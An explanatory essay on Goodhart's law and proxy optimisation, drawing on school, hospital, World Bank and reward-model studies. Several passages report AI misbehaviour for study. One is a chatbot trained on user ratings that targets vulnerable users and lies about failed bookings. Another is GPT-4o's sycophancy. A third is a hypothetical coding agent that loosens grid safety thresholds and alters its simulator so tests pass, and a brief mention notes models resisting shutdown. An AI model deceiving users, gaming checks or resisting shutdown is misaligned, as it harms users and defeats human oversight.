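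The panel's majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8 per cent of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. A poor indicator can also make a score less accurate. Averaging an indicator whose error variance is 1 with an independent one whose error variance is 4 gives an error variance of 1.25, worse than the first alone. But Kohli identified the best judge by checking the answers, and a designer without the answers might not know which judge to trust. The nine judges were right 67.5 per cent of the time on average, so the panel still beat a judge picked at random.

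These panels are only partly like a composite score. Their members are all estimates of the same quality, so the experiments show the effect of adding more estimates of that quality. A city that adds a measure of care to a score that had left it out is making a different kind of change, which the experiments don't test.

### The Doing Business index

The World Bank's *Doing Business* reports, first published in 2003, are closer to a composite score, although they scored countries rather than people. Later editions rated how easy it was to run a company in 190 economies by averaging scores for ten areas, such as taxes, building permits and contract enforcement. Governments treated the ranking as a target. India's government, for example, aimed for the top 50, and the country rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 one.

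The Bank ended the index in September 2021 after finding irregularities in the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions. A law firm that investigated for the Bank reported that staff had changed China's data for the 2018 edition, raising its rank from 85th to 78th. Covering ten areas gave little protection against this because the same organisation controlled the data for all of them.

The index's indicators also shared a weakness that didn't depend on anyone's dishonesty, because they relied heavily on experts' accounts of what the law required. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2015), in *How Business Is Done in the Developing World*, compared three of the index's measures with surveys of companies and found that the legally required times were a poor guide to how long companies actually waited. A government could therefore improve its rank by rewriting rules that officials didn't follow.

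The case shows that a broad index can still be manipulated, but it doesn't establish that a narrower one would have done better or that the ranking reduced anyone's welfare.

### Secret, random and changing measures

Manheim recommends diverse measures but warns that they have limits. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, science, art and physical education count for nothing, so adding even a rough measure of them can reduce the pressure to cut them. But testing more subjects does not stop pupils from cheating, and it may take up more teaching time. He suggests that designers imagine how people would game a score before adopting it.

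He also describes how designers can make a score harder to game by keeping the measures secret, setting the weights at random, changing the measures regularly, or choosing some of them after people have acted. Exams combine secrecy with change, since students know the subject but face new questions each year. Secrecy tends to wear off, however, because people work out what counts by seeing who gets rewarded, and managers may leak the formula if their own ratings depend on the results.

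Randomness can restrain a system that knows the formula, whereas keeping the formula secret from residents does not. Suppose a coin toss at the end of each year decides whether the town's score counts output and service or care and health. A system that must act before the toss gets the highest average score by treating all four attributes equally, which raises welfare to 20. The toss makes a narrow score work like a broad one, but only because every attribute has a chance of counting. If health had no chance of counting, the system would still push it to zero.

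The objection to all these methods is that they are unfair to the people scored. In the year of a toss, a resident at (7, 7, 1, 1) and another at (1, 1, 7, 7) have the same welfare and have used the same budget, but one scores 14 and the other 2. If the score decides who gets housing, one of them may lose a home by chance. Keeping the formula secret, as Colombia did with its second one, also makes a wrong score hard to contest. Manheim accepts that these methods can reduce fairness and trust, and says that public authorities have a greater obligation to be fair. A city could publish the procedure in advance and the weights afterwards. Residents could then check their records, although those who lost the toss would still have no remedy.

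### A test of breadth

To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to vary the number of indicators while keeping the optimisation pressure the same, and measure welfare independently of the score. Afrin and Shihab's experiment comes closest. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems, and panels of one to five AI judges chose among them. The researchers checked the chosen answers against the correct ones. They tested every possible combination of the five judges to separate the effect of panel size from the quality of particular judges.

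On one task with a weak model, using five judges instead of one raised the share of problems for which they picked a correct answer by about 3 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). Averaging all five judges' scores picked a correct answer for 10 per cent of the problems, although at least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37 per cent, so most of the possible improvement was missed. No other way of combining the scores clearly beat the average.

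A similar test of contribution scores would draw indicators at random from a large pool and give every score the same search budget. Some added indicators would repeat what the score already covered, and others would cover something new. Researchers would measure welfare using interviews and health records that the system never used. If the designers are right, welfare losses should shrink steadily as the score broadens. If one omission is enough to cause the harm, a nearly complete score should do about as badly as a narrow one under strong optimisation pressure. Repeating the test at several levels of pressure would show whether breadth prevents the harm or only delays it.

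Testing strong optimisation pressure on real residents could cause the harm being studied, so researchers would probably have to start with simulated residents. They would then have to choose a formula for their welfare, and in the town with four attributes, that choice alone determines whether counting a third attribute helps.

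## Who is harmed when the score goes up

The residents of the town with four attributes all lose the same amount. Real people differ, so some may lose more than others, and an average doesn't show who they are. If the average welfare of 1,000 residents falls by 1 point, each may have lost 1 point, or 20 may have lost 50 points each while the other 980 lost nothing.

Some of the best evidence on who is harmed comes from institutions that can influence whom their scores cover. When a school or hospital raises its average by keeping low scorers out of the count, those people may also lose lessons or treatment.

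### Suspensions at test time

Before 2002, Florida rewarded schools for their pupils' overall results in a state test, so a school could gain if its weakest pupils missed it. In 2006, the economist David Figlio published a study of whether schools used discipline to keep those pupils out of the test. According to Education Week's *Suspensions Kept Fla. Low Scorers Out of Tests, Study Says* (2006), he examined 41,803 incidents at 504 schools over four years. Each time, the school suspended two pupils, and in 60 per cent of incidents it suspended one for longer than the other.

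Suspensions averaged 2.35 days for lower-achieving pupils and 1.91 days for higher-achieving ones. The lower-achieving pupils may have played a bigger part in the incidents, which could explain the gap. But the gap grew substantially in the weeks of the test, and only in the grades whose results counted for the school. Differences in behaviour could explain that growth only if they had also grown in those weeks and grades.

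Jay Greene, a researcher who had also studied Florida's tests, told Education Week that the study was valid but the effects were relatively minimal. The average difference in suspension length is less than half a day, and the extra time keeps a pupil out of a test only if it covers the test day. But any harm from the practice fell on pupils who were already behind.

A spokeswoman for the state said that schools no longer had this incentive, because Florida had rewarded improvement instead since 2002. But rewarding improvement may only change which pupils a school gains by excluding. Suppose one pupil scored 40 last year and will probably score 50 this year, while another scored 80 and will probably score 81. A school judged on its average score gains if the first pupil is absent, while a school judged on its average improvement gains if the second is absent.

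### Surgery report cards

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass patients, and in 1992 it added each surgeon's. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Supporters expected these report cards to help patients find the best surgeons and give all surgeons a reason to improve.

A surgeon can also lower a death rate by turning away the patients most likely to die. Suppose 90 healthier patients each have a 2 per cent chance of dying after surgery. Ten sicker patients each have a 20 per cent chance of dying with surgery and a 40 per cent chance without it. A surgeon who operates on all 100 can expect a death rate of 3.8 per cent. Operating on only the healthier 90 cuts the published rate to 2 per cent, but raises expected deaths among all 100 from 3.8 to 5.8.

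Both states adjusted their figures for how ill the patients were, which should have reduced this incentive. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, give two reasons it might persist. Surgeons know things that the state's database leaves out, such as how severe a patient's diabetes is. They may also fear that a few unlucky deaths will ruin their reputation, even if the adjustment is right on average. In one survey of cardiac surgeons, 63 per cent said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

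Dranove and colleagues measured the effects using the records of elderly patients on Medicare, the American public insurance programme, from 1987 to 1994. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. They also followed everyone who reached hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they later had surgery. Because a heart attack is an emergency, surgeons have little say over who is in that group.

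The share of bypass patients who died within a year fell by about 1 percentage point, but the patients having surgery were also less ill than before. Their hospital use in the year before the operation fell by about 4 to 5 per cent relative to other states, while heart attack patients as a whole showed no such fall. Earlier researchers had taken similar falls in deaths as evidence of better care.

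The table shows the estimated effects of the report cards on heart attack patients over the following year, in percentage points. The sicker patients are the 29 per cent who had been in hospital in the year before their heart attack. Angioplasty, which widens a blocked artery with a balloon, is an alternative to bypass surgery.

| Event within a year | All patients | Healthier patients | Sicker patients |
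|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass surgery | +0.60 | +0.81 | +0.16 |
| Angioplasty | −1.69 | −1.73 | −1.50 |
| Readmission with heart failure | +0.50 | −0.20 | +2.07 |
| Readmission with another heart attack | +0.02 | −0.15 | +0.40 |

Sicker patients had more repeat heart attacks, even though the average change across all patients was almost zero. Their readmissions with heart failure also rose by a large amount relative to the usual rate of 9.4 per cent for all patients. The evidence on deaths is weaker because it depends on when the report cards took effect. The death rate among sicker patients rose by 0.82 percentage points assuming a 1993 start in both states, but there was no clear rise assuming New York's started in 1991.

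How the report cards caused this harm is less certain. In the table, sicker patients had about as many bypass operations as before, and the fall in angioplasties is too small to account for all the readmissions. Dranove and colleagues suspect that delays and general caution about treating very ill people also contributed. When they compared the two states with only Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey, however, bypass surgery among sicker patients fell by about 1 point and angioplasty by 2, and readmissions with heart failure rose by about 1.5.

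Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) points out that patients choose surgeons while surgeons choose patients, so it is hard to separate the two. Some of the movement was probably good for patients, since more of the severely ill heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals after the report cards appeared. The data cover only the first few years, and Dranove and colleagues say the long-run benefits could be large, for instance if weaker surgeons stop operating. They suggest publishing results for everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has an operation, which would make it harder to improve the figures by refusing to operate.

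### Waiting-time targets in England

Strong pressure on a score doesn't always have this result. In 2000, the English government announced maximum waiting times for planned hospital treatment. The limit was 18 months by March 2001 and fell in steps to 6 months by December 2005. Under this policy, which critics called "targets and terror", the government published each hospital's performance, and managers of hospitals that did badly could lose their jobs.

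Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, estimated the effect of these penalties by comparing England with Scotland, which had shared England's health policy until 1999 but did not adopt them. Relative to Scotland, the average English wait fell by 13 days. Waits at the 90th percentile fell by 55 days, while the shortest waits rose by about a day. English hospitals also admitted 11 per cent more patients for planned treatment.

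Other comparisons support the main result. *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) found that long waits became less common in England whether it used published or unpublished data, though the estimates differed between the two. A later summary from the Office of Health Economics (OHE, 2016) puts the fall in the share of patients waiting over six months at 6 or 7 percentage points. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) used Wales as the comparison, and an earlier version of that work also found that the targets shortened waits.

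Propper and colleagues then checked whether, as critics had predicted, hospitals had neglected emergencies, sent patients home too soon or treated patients with long waits ahead of more urgent cases. Emergency admissions and lengths of stay did not change relative to Scotland. The death rate within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points, and by 2.1 points among emergency heart attack patients. The share of urgent cases admitted within two weeks fell in England, but this result is harder to interpret because the two countries had begun to diverge before the policy started.

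Propper and colleagues found that hospitals took people off the count. The targets ignored patients whom a hospital had suspended from its waiting list, for example because they weren't medically ready, or removed altogether. The researchers measured the pressure on a hospital by the share of its waiting patients who would miss the target unless it treated them within three months. For each extra percentage point of pressure, the average hospital admitted about 40 more patients a quarter, but it also removed about 14 more and suspended about 8 more.

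They concluded that this was probably either better management of the lists or too rare to affect overall results. But the death rates they used covered only people treated in hospital. They acknowledged that suspended patients waited longer than they otherwise would have, and that removed patients may have had no hospital treatment.

### Why the English targets did less harm

The simplest way to meet a waiting-time target is to treat people sooner, which is what the patients want. A surgeon's death rate measures something important too, but refusing to operate can be the easiest way to improve it.

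A hospital could not make up for one patient's 19-month wait by treating another within a week, as it could have under a target for average waits. The targets therefore directed effort towards the patients who had waited longest, and their waits fell most.

Propper and colleagues suggest that circumstances helped as well. Almost everyone agreed that the waits were too long, and hospitals knew the future targets years ahead, so they had time to reorganise. The government also gave them more money. The results held when the researchers adjusted for spending and staffing, but extra money makes it easier to treat long waiters without taking treatment from anyone else.

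The contrast may be partly due to which patients the researchers followed. If Dranove and colleagues had studied only people who had bypass surgery, they would have concluded that the report cards saved lives. Propper and colleagues partly avoided this error by including emergency heart attack patients, whom hospitals can't easily turn away. But we can't tell from those patients' results what happened to someone a hospital removed from its waiting list for a hip replacement.

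### Training a chatbot on users' approval

A surgeon or a school can leave people out, but a system that talks to people can also influence how they rate it. Chatbot developers have an incentive to train on users' ratings, which cost less than paid raters' judgements and may lead to a product that people use more. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used simulated users to test what this kind of training can do.

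The researchers started with a chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. A second language model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. The researchers then retrained the chatbot to imitate the conversations with especially good ratings and avoid those with especially bad ones. They repeated this process until the ratings stopped rising.

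When all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the chatbot learned it within a few rounds. In conversations modelled on therapy, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal. In a booking task where the booking tool always failed, it told users their bookings had gone through, because the users couldn't see the error and rated the lie well.

Williams and colleagues thought it unrealistic that every therapy user would reward harmful advice, so they divided these users into two groups, one described as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and the other as independent. Only the first group gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. Even when this group made up just 2 per cent of users, the chatbot learned to recognise its members from their background information and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The results held even when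 the chatbot was not told outright that these users were gullible.

The researchers tried two safeguards. First, they mixed ordinary safety training into each round. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the total, but it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests. Second, they used another AI model to screen out harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot went from lying about bookings to trying to talk users out of making them, for example by questioning whether the weather was good enough for the trip.

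Standard tests for flattery and toxic language were also poor at finding the problem. When 2 per cent of the therapy users were vulnerable, the chatbot scored no worse on these tests than before training. The tests don't use the conversations in which the chatbot had learned to misbehave.

Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward particular kinds of harm, so the experiment can't show how common such users really are. They also admit that one of their four settings was unrealistic, because users who took a harmful action on the chatbot's advice always enjoyed it. The results do show that a chatbot can behave well with 98 per cent of users and still seriously harm the rest. The researchers got similar results with larger models from the Gemma-2 family.

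### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI soon provided a real example of training on users' ratings. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It lists mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour as concerns.

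The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that its changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". According to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, ChatGPT's new memory feature strengthened the effect, and OpenAI had no test for excessive agreeableness. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but users in a trial had rated it well. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the company decided to release it because of these ratings.

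The favourable average in the trial ratings misled the people who relied on it. But the episode doesn't show that the harm fell mainly on a vulnerable minority. The flattery was widespread enough that many users noticed and complained, which probably helped OpenAI correct it quickly. A model that flattered only the most suggestible 2 per cent of users would have drawn fewer complaints, and those users might have been the least likely to complain.

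OpenAI said it had not fully appreciated how many people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. Nobody knows what share of them resemble the vulnerable users in the experiment, but 2 per cent would be 10 million people.

### Where the score is easiest to move

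An optimiser gains most for its effort where the score is easiest to raise, so it may target even a small minority of users. Suppose a manipulative reply raises a vulnerable user's rating by 4 points and lowers anyone else's by 2. If a system has to treat everyone alike, manipulation raises its average rating only if more than a third of users are vulnerable. If only 2 per cent are, manipulation lowers the average by 1.88 points. But if the system can tell users apart, it can manipulate only the vulnerable ones, which raises the average by 0.08 points and would still raise it slightly if there were even fewer of them.

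The risk of concentrated harm therefore depends on how much information the optimiser has about each person. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the paid raters who judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses common among them. Users, by contrast, reveal a lot about themselves in conversation. A city that calculates contribution scores would have even more information, since it would hold records of every resident's work, health and family.

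The people whose scores are easiest to move sometimes benefit and sometimes suffer, depending on how the score is raised. The English targets gave hospitals a reason to move long-waiting patients off the list, and most of these patients benefited because the main way to do that was to treat them. In Florida and New York, it was easier to raise a score by excluding a person than by helping them. The suggestible users were easier to mislead than to help. People can also suffer because their scores are hard to move, like the jobseekers whom Campbell's employment office neglected.

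Protection matters because it changes which of these methods is easiest for an institution to use. Exclusion is harder if a patient can demand a second opinion or a pupil's parents can challenge a suspension. People who are ill, isolated or poor often find it harder to object. They may also find it harder to raise their own scores, so the social burden of a strict rule can fall more heavily on them. A score can also miss them without anyone intending it, as the hospital algorithm missed sick Black patients.

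Harm can still be widespread when everyone has the same weakness. None of the users in the booking task could see that the tool had failed, so the chatbot could mislead any of them, not just the gullible ones. A contribution score that left out sleep could likewise hurt nearly everyone it covered.

### Counting the people who leave

To find out how harm is distributed, researchers would need to list everyone in a population before the optimisation starts, follow all of them, including those who leave or whom the system stops counting, and report changes in welfare separately for different groups. Dranove and colleagues did much of this by following heart attack patients instead of surgical patients, and it reversed the conclusion about who had benefited.

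The usual categories, such as age, sex and income, may not be enough to identify the people harmed, and would not necessarily have been enough for the suggestible users in the chatbot experiment. Researchers could also expose a randomly chosen group to the system and compare its worst-off 2 per cent with the worst-off 2 per cent of an unexposed group. The gap between the two groups will be about the same at every level of welfare if everyone loses equally, but much larger at the bottom if the harm falls on a few people who end up among the worst off.

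Detecting harm to a small group requires a large study. A random sample of 50 users has a 36 per cent chance of including nobody from a vulnerable group that makes up 2 per cent of users. If a trial needs 400 people in each arm to detect a certain harm, it needs 20,000 in each arm to detect the same harm within that group. Researchers also have to choose their groups in advance. If they tested 20 unrelated groups at the usual 5 per cent threshold, they would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm even if the system harmed nobody.

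To test the role of personal information, researchers could train two copies of a system on the same score and give only one of them access to people's individual records. If targeting causes the harm, that harm should be more concentrated under the system with the records.

In England, the remaining uncertainty is about a fairly small number of people. The waiting-list data gave totals for removals and suspensions but did not identify the patients, so Propper and colleagues could not find out what happened to them. If the data had identified them, researchers could have checked later hospital and death records to see whether the shorter waits came partly from leaving these patients worse off.

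## Whether optimisation can be stopped before it does harm

If the system in the town with four attributes had stopped when the score reached 10, it would only have helped the residents. Most of the five views allow for cases like this, where mild optimisation helps and only further optimisation does harm. The turning point is hard to spot in time because the town's score keeps rising after welfare has started to fall.

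### Measuring the turning point in language models

Researchers had often seen language models get worse when developers trained them too hard against a reward model, but had rarely measured the effect carefully because doing so takes a great many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), whose scores they treated as the truth. This "gold" model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues used most of these choices to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

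They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its answers get higher proxy scores. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and the original model's gold score is 0, the gold score R followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

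Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how fast the gains wear off. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to 0 at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it returns to 0 at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

Suppose the peak for best-of-n comes at d = 2, which means choosing from about 150 answers. Choosing from only 6 would give about three-quarters of the maximum gain, while choosing from 24 million would cancel the gain. Stopping well before the peak therefore gives up fairly little of the gain.

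Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They note that well-behaved random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score, because such noise would only slow its rise.

Larger proxies and more data led to higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model before its gold score peaked than best-of-n did, so a developer can't find a safe divergence for one method and apply it to the other. Penalising divergence worked like stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

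The gold model is only a substitute for human judgement. If both it and the proxies overrate long answers, for example, the gold score will keep rising after people have begun to find the answers worse. The researchers could see the peak only because they could score any answer with the gold model. To find the peak in practice, a developer would have to keep asking people to judge answers, and a city would have to keep measuring how well its residents live.

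### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They wanted to know how far developers can safely optimise with a given amount of data. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons, and found that the gain in gold score grows roughly in proportion to

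√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. This formula accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in their results.

They also prove a limit on the gain in a simplified model. The possible answers have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random share p of them relevant. The gain is then at most

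σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

If p is 0.01 and M is 10,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 5.3, so allowing a divergence of more than 5.3 nats can't raise the limit. With a million comparisons, the logarithm is 9.9, so a hundred times as much data raises the greatest possible gain by only 37 per cent.

This lets developers calculate a rough stopping point from the amount of data, without measuring the true reward during training. But that is the point where the possible gains run out, which may not be where harm begins. The model also assumes that the comparisons reflect everything that matters, which a city's records of paid work would not.

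### Stopping early

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain the turning point with geometry. They study agents in small simulated worlds and describe each policy by how often the agent takes each action in each situation. Described this way, the possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Each reward function is a direction in this space, and policies further in that direction earn more reward.

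We can picture the policies as places on a map. The proxy rises fastest to the east and true welfare rises fastest 60 degrees north of east, each by 1 point per kilometre. As the system travels east, welfare rises by half a point per kilometre. Then the system reaches a wall that runs 60 degrees south of east. Following the wall still raises the proxy by half a point per kilometre, but it lowers welfare at the same rate.

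The stopping rule needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and true welfare. The system should stop as soon as the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its fastest possible gain. Suppose the system moves at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, so that the proxy rises at cos φ times its fastest rate. The direction of true welfare could be as much as φ + θ away from the system's path, and welfare is sure to rise only if that total is under 90 degrees, which means cos φ must be greater than sin θ. On the map, sin 60° is about 0.87 and the proxy's gain along the wall is 0.5, so the system stops at the wall.

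The same geometry applies to the town, where the angle between the score and welfare is 45 degrees. The table shows where the rule would stop the system if the designers assumed other angles.

| Angle assumed | Score when the system stops | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 13.9 | 16.4 |
| 30° | 12.2 | 19.3 |
| 45° | 10 | 20 |
| 60° | 7.1 | 19.3 |
| 80° | 2.5 | 16.4 |

With the correct angle, the system stops at the best state. Moderate errors in the angle lose little of the benefit, but designers who were far too confident in their score, or far too cautious, would lose nearly all of it.

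Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on grids, cliffs and other simple worlds, using proxies that mixed the true reward with a random one. In 19.3 per cent of experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. The rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The loss is this large because the rule is designed for the worst case, so it can stop optimisation that would have raised the true reward. For example, if welfare on the map had risen fastest 60 degrees south of east instead, following the wall would have raised it by one point per kilometre.

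The stopping rule also requires an estimate of the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it with an expensive measure of the true reward, such as expert judgement. If the estimate is too low, the rule may in the worst case give no protection.

### Choosing at random from the better options

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposed the quantilizer, a system that looks for a good option instead of the best one. Cross and colleagues showed that catastrophic values can pass strict tests, and they recommend such designs over relying on tests alone.

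A city using a quantilizer would first choose a source of ordinary actions, such as the plans its officials normally write. The system would rank these plans by their scores and pick one at random from the top fraction q. No plan is more than 1/q times as likely to be picked this way as it would be in an ordinary draw from the source. Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm of ordinary plans, as long as harm is never negative.

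Suppose one ordinary plan in 10,000 would cause a disaster that reduces welfare by 1,000 points, and the rest are harmless. Choosing an ordinary plan at random has an expected loss of 0.1 points. Choosing at random from the top-scoring 1% of ordinary plans (q = 0.01) has an expected loss of at most 10 points, even if all the disastrous plans are in that 1%. A system that always picked the highest-scoring plan might choose a disaster every time and lose 1,000 points.

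Lowering q brings diminishing benefits. If scores follow a normal curve, the top 10 per cent average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 1 per cent about 2.67. Lowering q from 10 to 1 per cent therefore increases the gain over the mean by about half, but makes the limit on expected harm ten times as high.

The limit holds whatever the errors in the score look like, which is useful when nobody knows how heavy their tail is. But it covers only one decision. At a 1 per cent risk each time, a city that chose 100 plans independently would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster. Some plans may also be harmless in one district but ruinous if all three adopt them, and if the system chose separately for three districts, a particular combination of plans could become a million times as likely as before.

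### Penalties for unfamiliar behaviour

Developers can also let a system search freely but penalise it for moving away from its usual behaviour. The standard penalty compares the actions the old and new systems would take in each situation. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead proposes comparing how often the two systems end up in each situation and take each action there.

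The two comparisons can give very different results. Suppose a system that manages clinic lists makes one decision a week about each patient, and a new version has a 2 per cent chance each week of removing a patient for good. Its weekly decisions about patients still on the list look almost the same as the old version's, but after a year it will have removed about 65 per cent of the patients.

Laidlaw and colleagues also replace the KL divergence with the χ² divergence. This is the average, over ordinary behaviour, of the squared proportional change in how often each situation and action occurs. A short calculation shows why it helps. Measure the proxy and the true reward in standard deviations under ordinary behaviour, and let r be the correlation between them there. If the proxy rises by h, the true reward rises by at least

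(h − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

If r is 0.8, h is 1 and χ² is 2, the true reward is certain to rise by about 0.19. If the same gain in the proxy requires the system to move far enough that χ² reaches 4, the true reward may fall.

The χ² divergence also detects rare, extreme exploits that a KL penalty can miss when errors have a heavy tail. In the earlier example of a model that gets absurd rewards in one case out of 100,000, the KL divergence is close to zero, but the χ² divergence is about 100,000.

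Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties in several simulated environments known for reward hacking. Penalising changes in situations led to higher true reward than penalising changes in actions in every environment. The χ² penalty often did better than the KL penalty, and its results depended less on the exact strength chosen.

The guarantee requires the score to track welfare under ordinary behaviour, and designers can check that only by measuring welfare. They must also estimate how often the system reaches rare situations, which is hard because ordinary records contain few of them.

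### Changing the score along the way

Designers could also change what the system optimises instead of stopping it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model so that the human inspects the world at regular intervals, then gives the robot a new proxy, keeps the old one or switches the robot off.

Without further assumptions, the only safe choice is to switch the robot off immediately, since it might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a scored one. One such assumption is that the robot is efficient, meaning that it takes from omitted attributes only what it needs to raise the proxy. An efficient robot will improve the world if the proxy covers the attributes with the greatest sensitivity, or utility gained per unit of resources, and the robot changes the world only slightly between inspections.

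In the town, output and service start with a sensitivity of 0.5, while care and health start at about 0.07, so the contribution score is the right proxy at first. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are equal, and the human should switch the robot off.

However, the robot must not move too quickly. Suppose it raises the score by 6 points between inspections. When the score is 8, output and service are still the most sensitive attributes, so the human lets the robot continue. At the next inspection, the score is 14 and welfare has fallen back to its starting value of 16.

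Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how to reach the best possible state. At each inspection, the human chooses a proxy made up of the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot keeps all the others constant.

Neth objects that this solution requires measurements that were unavailable, which is why a proxy was needed. Any attribute might become the most sensitive one, so the human must be able to measure all of them. Calculating sensitivities also requires knowing true utility, and the robot can hardly hold an attribute constant if nobody can measure it.

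Neth suggests a less demanding method, which he calls "chill optimization". The designers build the best proxy they can, optimise it, and stop as soon as life seems to be getting worse. They then try to build a better proxy and start again. They only need to know whether true utility is rising or falling. The method doesn't guarantee an improvement, because utility may fall from the start. It also works only if people can switch the system off. Neth mentions some evidence that language models resist being shut down, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

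### Goldilocks' law

All these methods assume that some amount of optimisation is useful. Marklund and colleagues prove this for their model and call the result Goldilocks' law.

One system starts with the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the world or people's preferences, and gives each the same probability. It then shifts probability towards the policies that the proxy rates highly, with a penalty for moving away from the even mix. However little information the designers can supply, some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure will do better on average than the starting mix. This requires only that some of the starting policies may turn out to be better than others.

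Suppose one of two starting policies is worth 1 and the other 0, and a proxy picks out the better one 51 per cent of the time. The proxy provides only about 0.0003 bits of information about which is better, but following it gives an average value of 0.51, compared with 0.50 from choosing at random. More generally, a very slight shift towards policies with higher proxy scores raises average true value whenever proxy score and true value are positively correlated across the starting policies.

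The theorem doesn't specify which proxy to use or how hard to optimise it, and the improvement may be as small as the one in the example. The theorem's starting point may also describe a city poorly, because city officials already know a good deal about their residents.

The risk of harm depends on the agent's capability as well as on optimisation pressure. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns rewards for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages happen because equipment shuts itself down when readings cross a safety threshold. A very capable agent loosens the thresholds and then alters the simulator so that its code still passes, which creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that could change neither the thresholds nor the simulator would have to look for safer ways to reduce outages.

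### Stopping a system that runs a city

One difficulty Neth raises is that a policy's effects on people's lives may take years to appear. Suppose the town's score rises by 1 point a year and welfare figures take three years to collect. Welfare first falls in the year the score reaches 11. By the time officials see the figures for that year, the score is 14 and welfare has fallen to 16.

The first fall is also hard to detect, since welfare drops only from 20 to about 19.9. If residents' welfare has a standard deviation of 5, officials would have to survey about 31,000 people each year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop. A survey of about 470 people a year could detect the drop between scores of 12 and 13, but by then welfare is already falling quickly.

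Neth adds that other events can change welfare at the same time. A recession might lower it by 2 points while the system raises it by 1, so officials who looked only at the total would stop a system that was helping. In a boom, they might keep one that was doing harm. They could separate the two effects by comparing the city with similar places that don't use the system, if any exist.

Officials who know that a score is doing harm may still be unable to stop using it. Neth mentions legal and institutional reasons to continue. Once a city has used contribution scores to set budgets, sign contracts and allocate housing, stopping the system would disrupt all of these and could leave residents with high scores worse off. Even if the city stopped promptly, a carer's health might not recover and a closed clinic might not reopen.

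Another problem with quantilizers and penalties is that they treat ordinary behaviour as a safe starting point. The American hospitals that selected patients by predicted cost had ordinarily spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Correcting this would have more than doubled the Black share of patients getting extra help, and a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour would discourage such a large change. A quantilizer would also help little here, because with q = 0.01 its limit on harm gives no protection against an injustice that already occurs in more than 1 per cent of ordinary decisions.

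A city could use a fairer set of plans as its baseline, but somebody would have to decide which plans were fair, and they couldn't determine that from the score.

### Trials with a stopping rule

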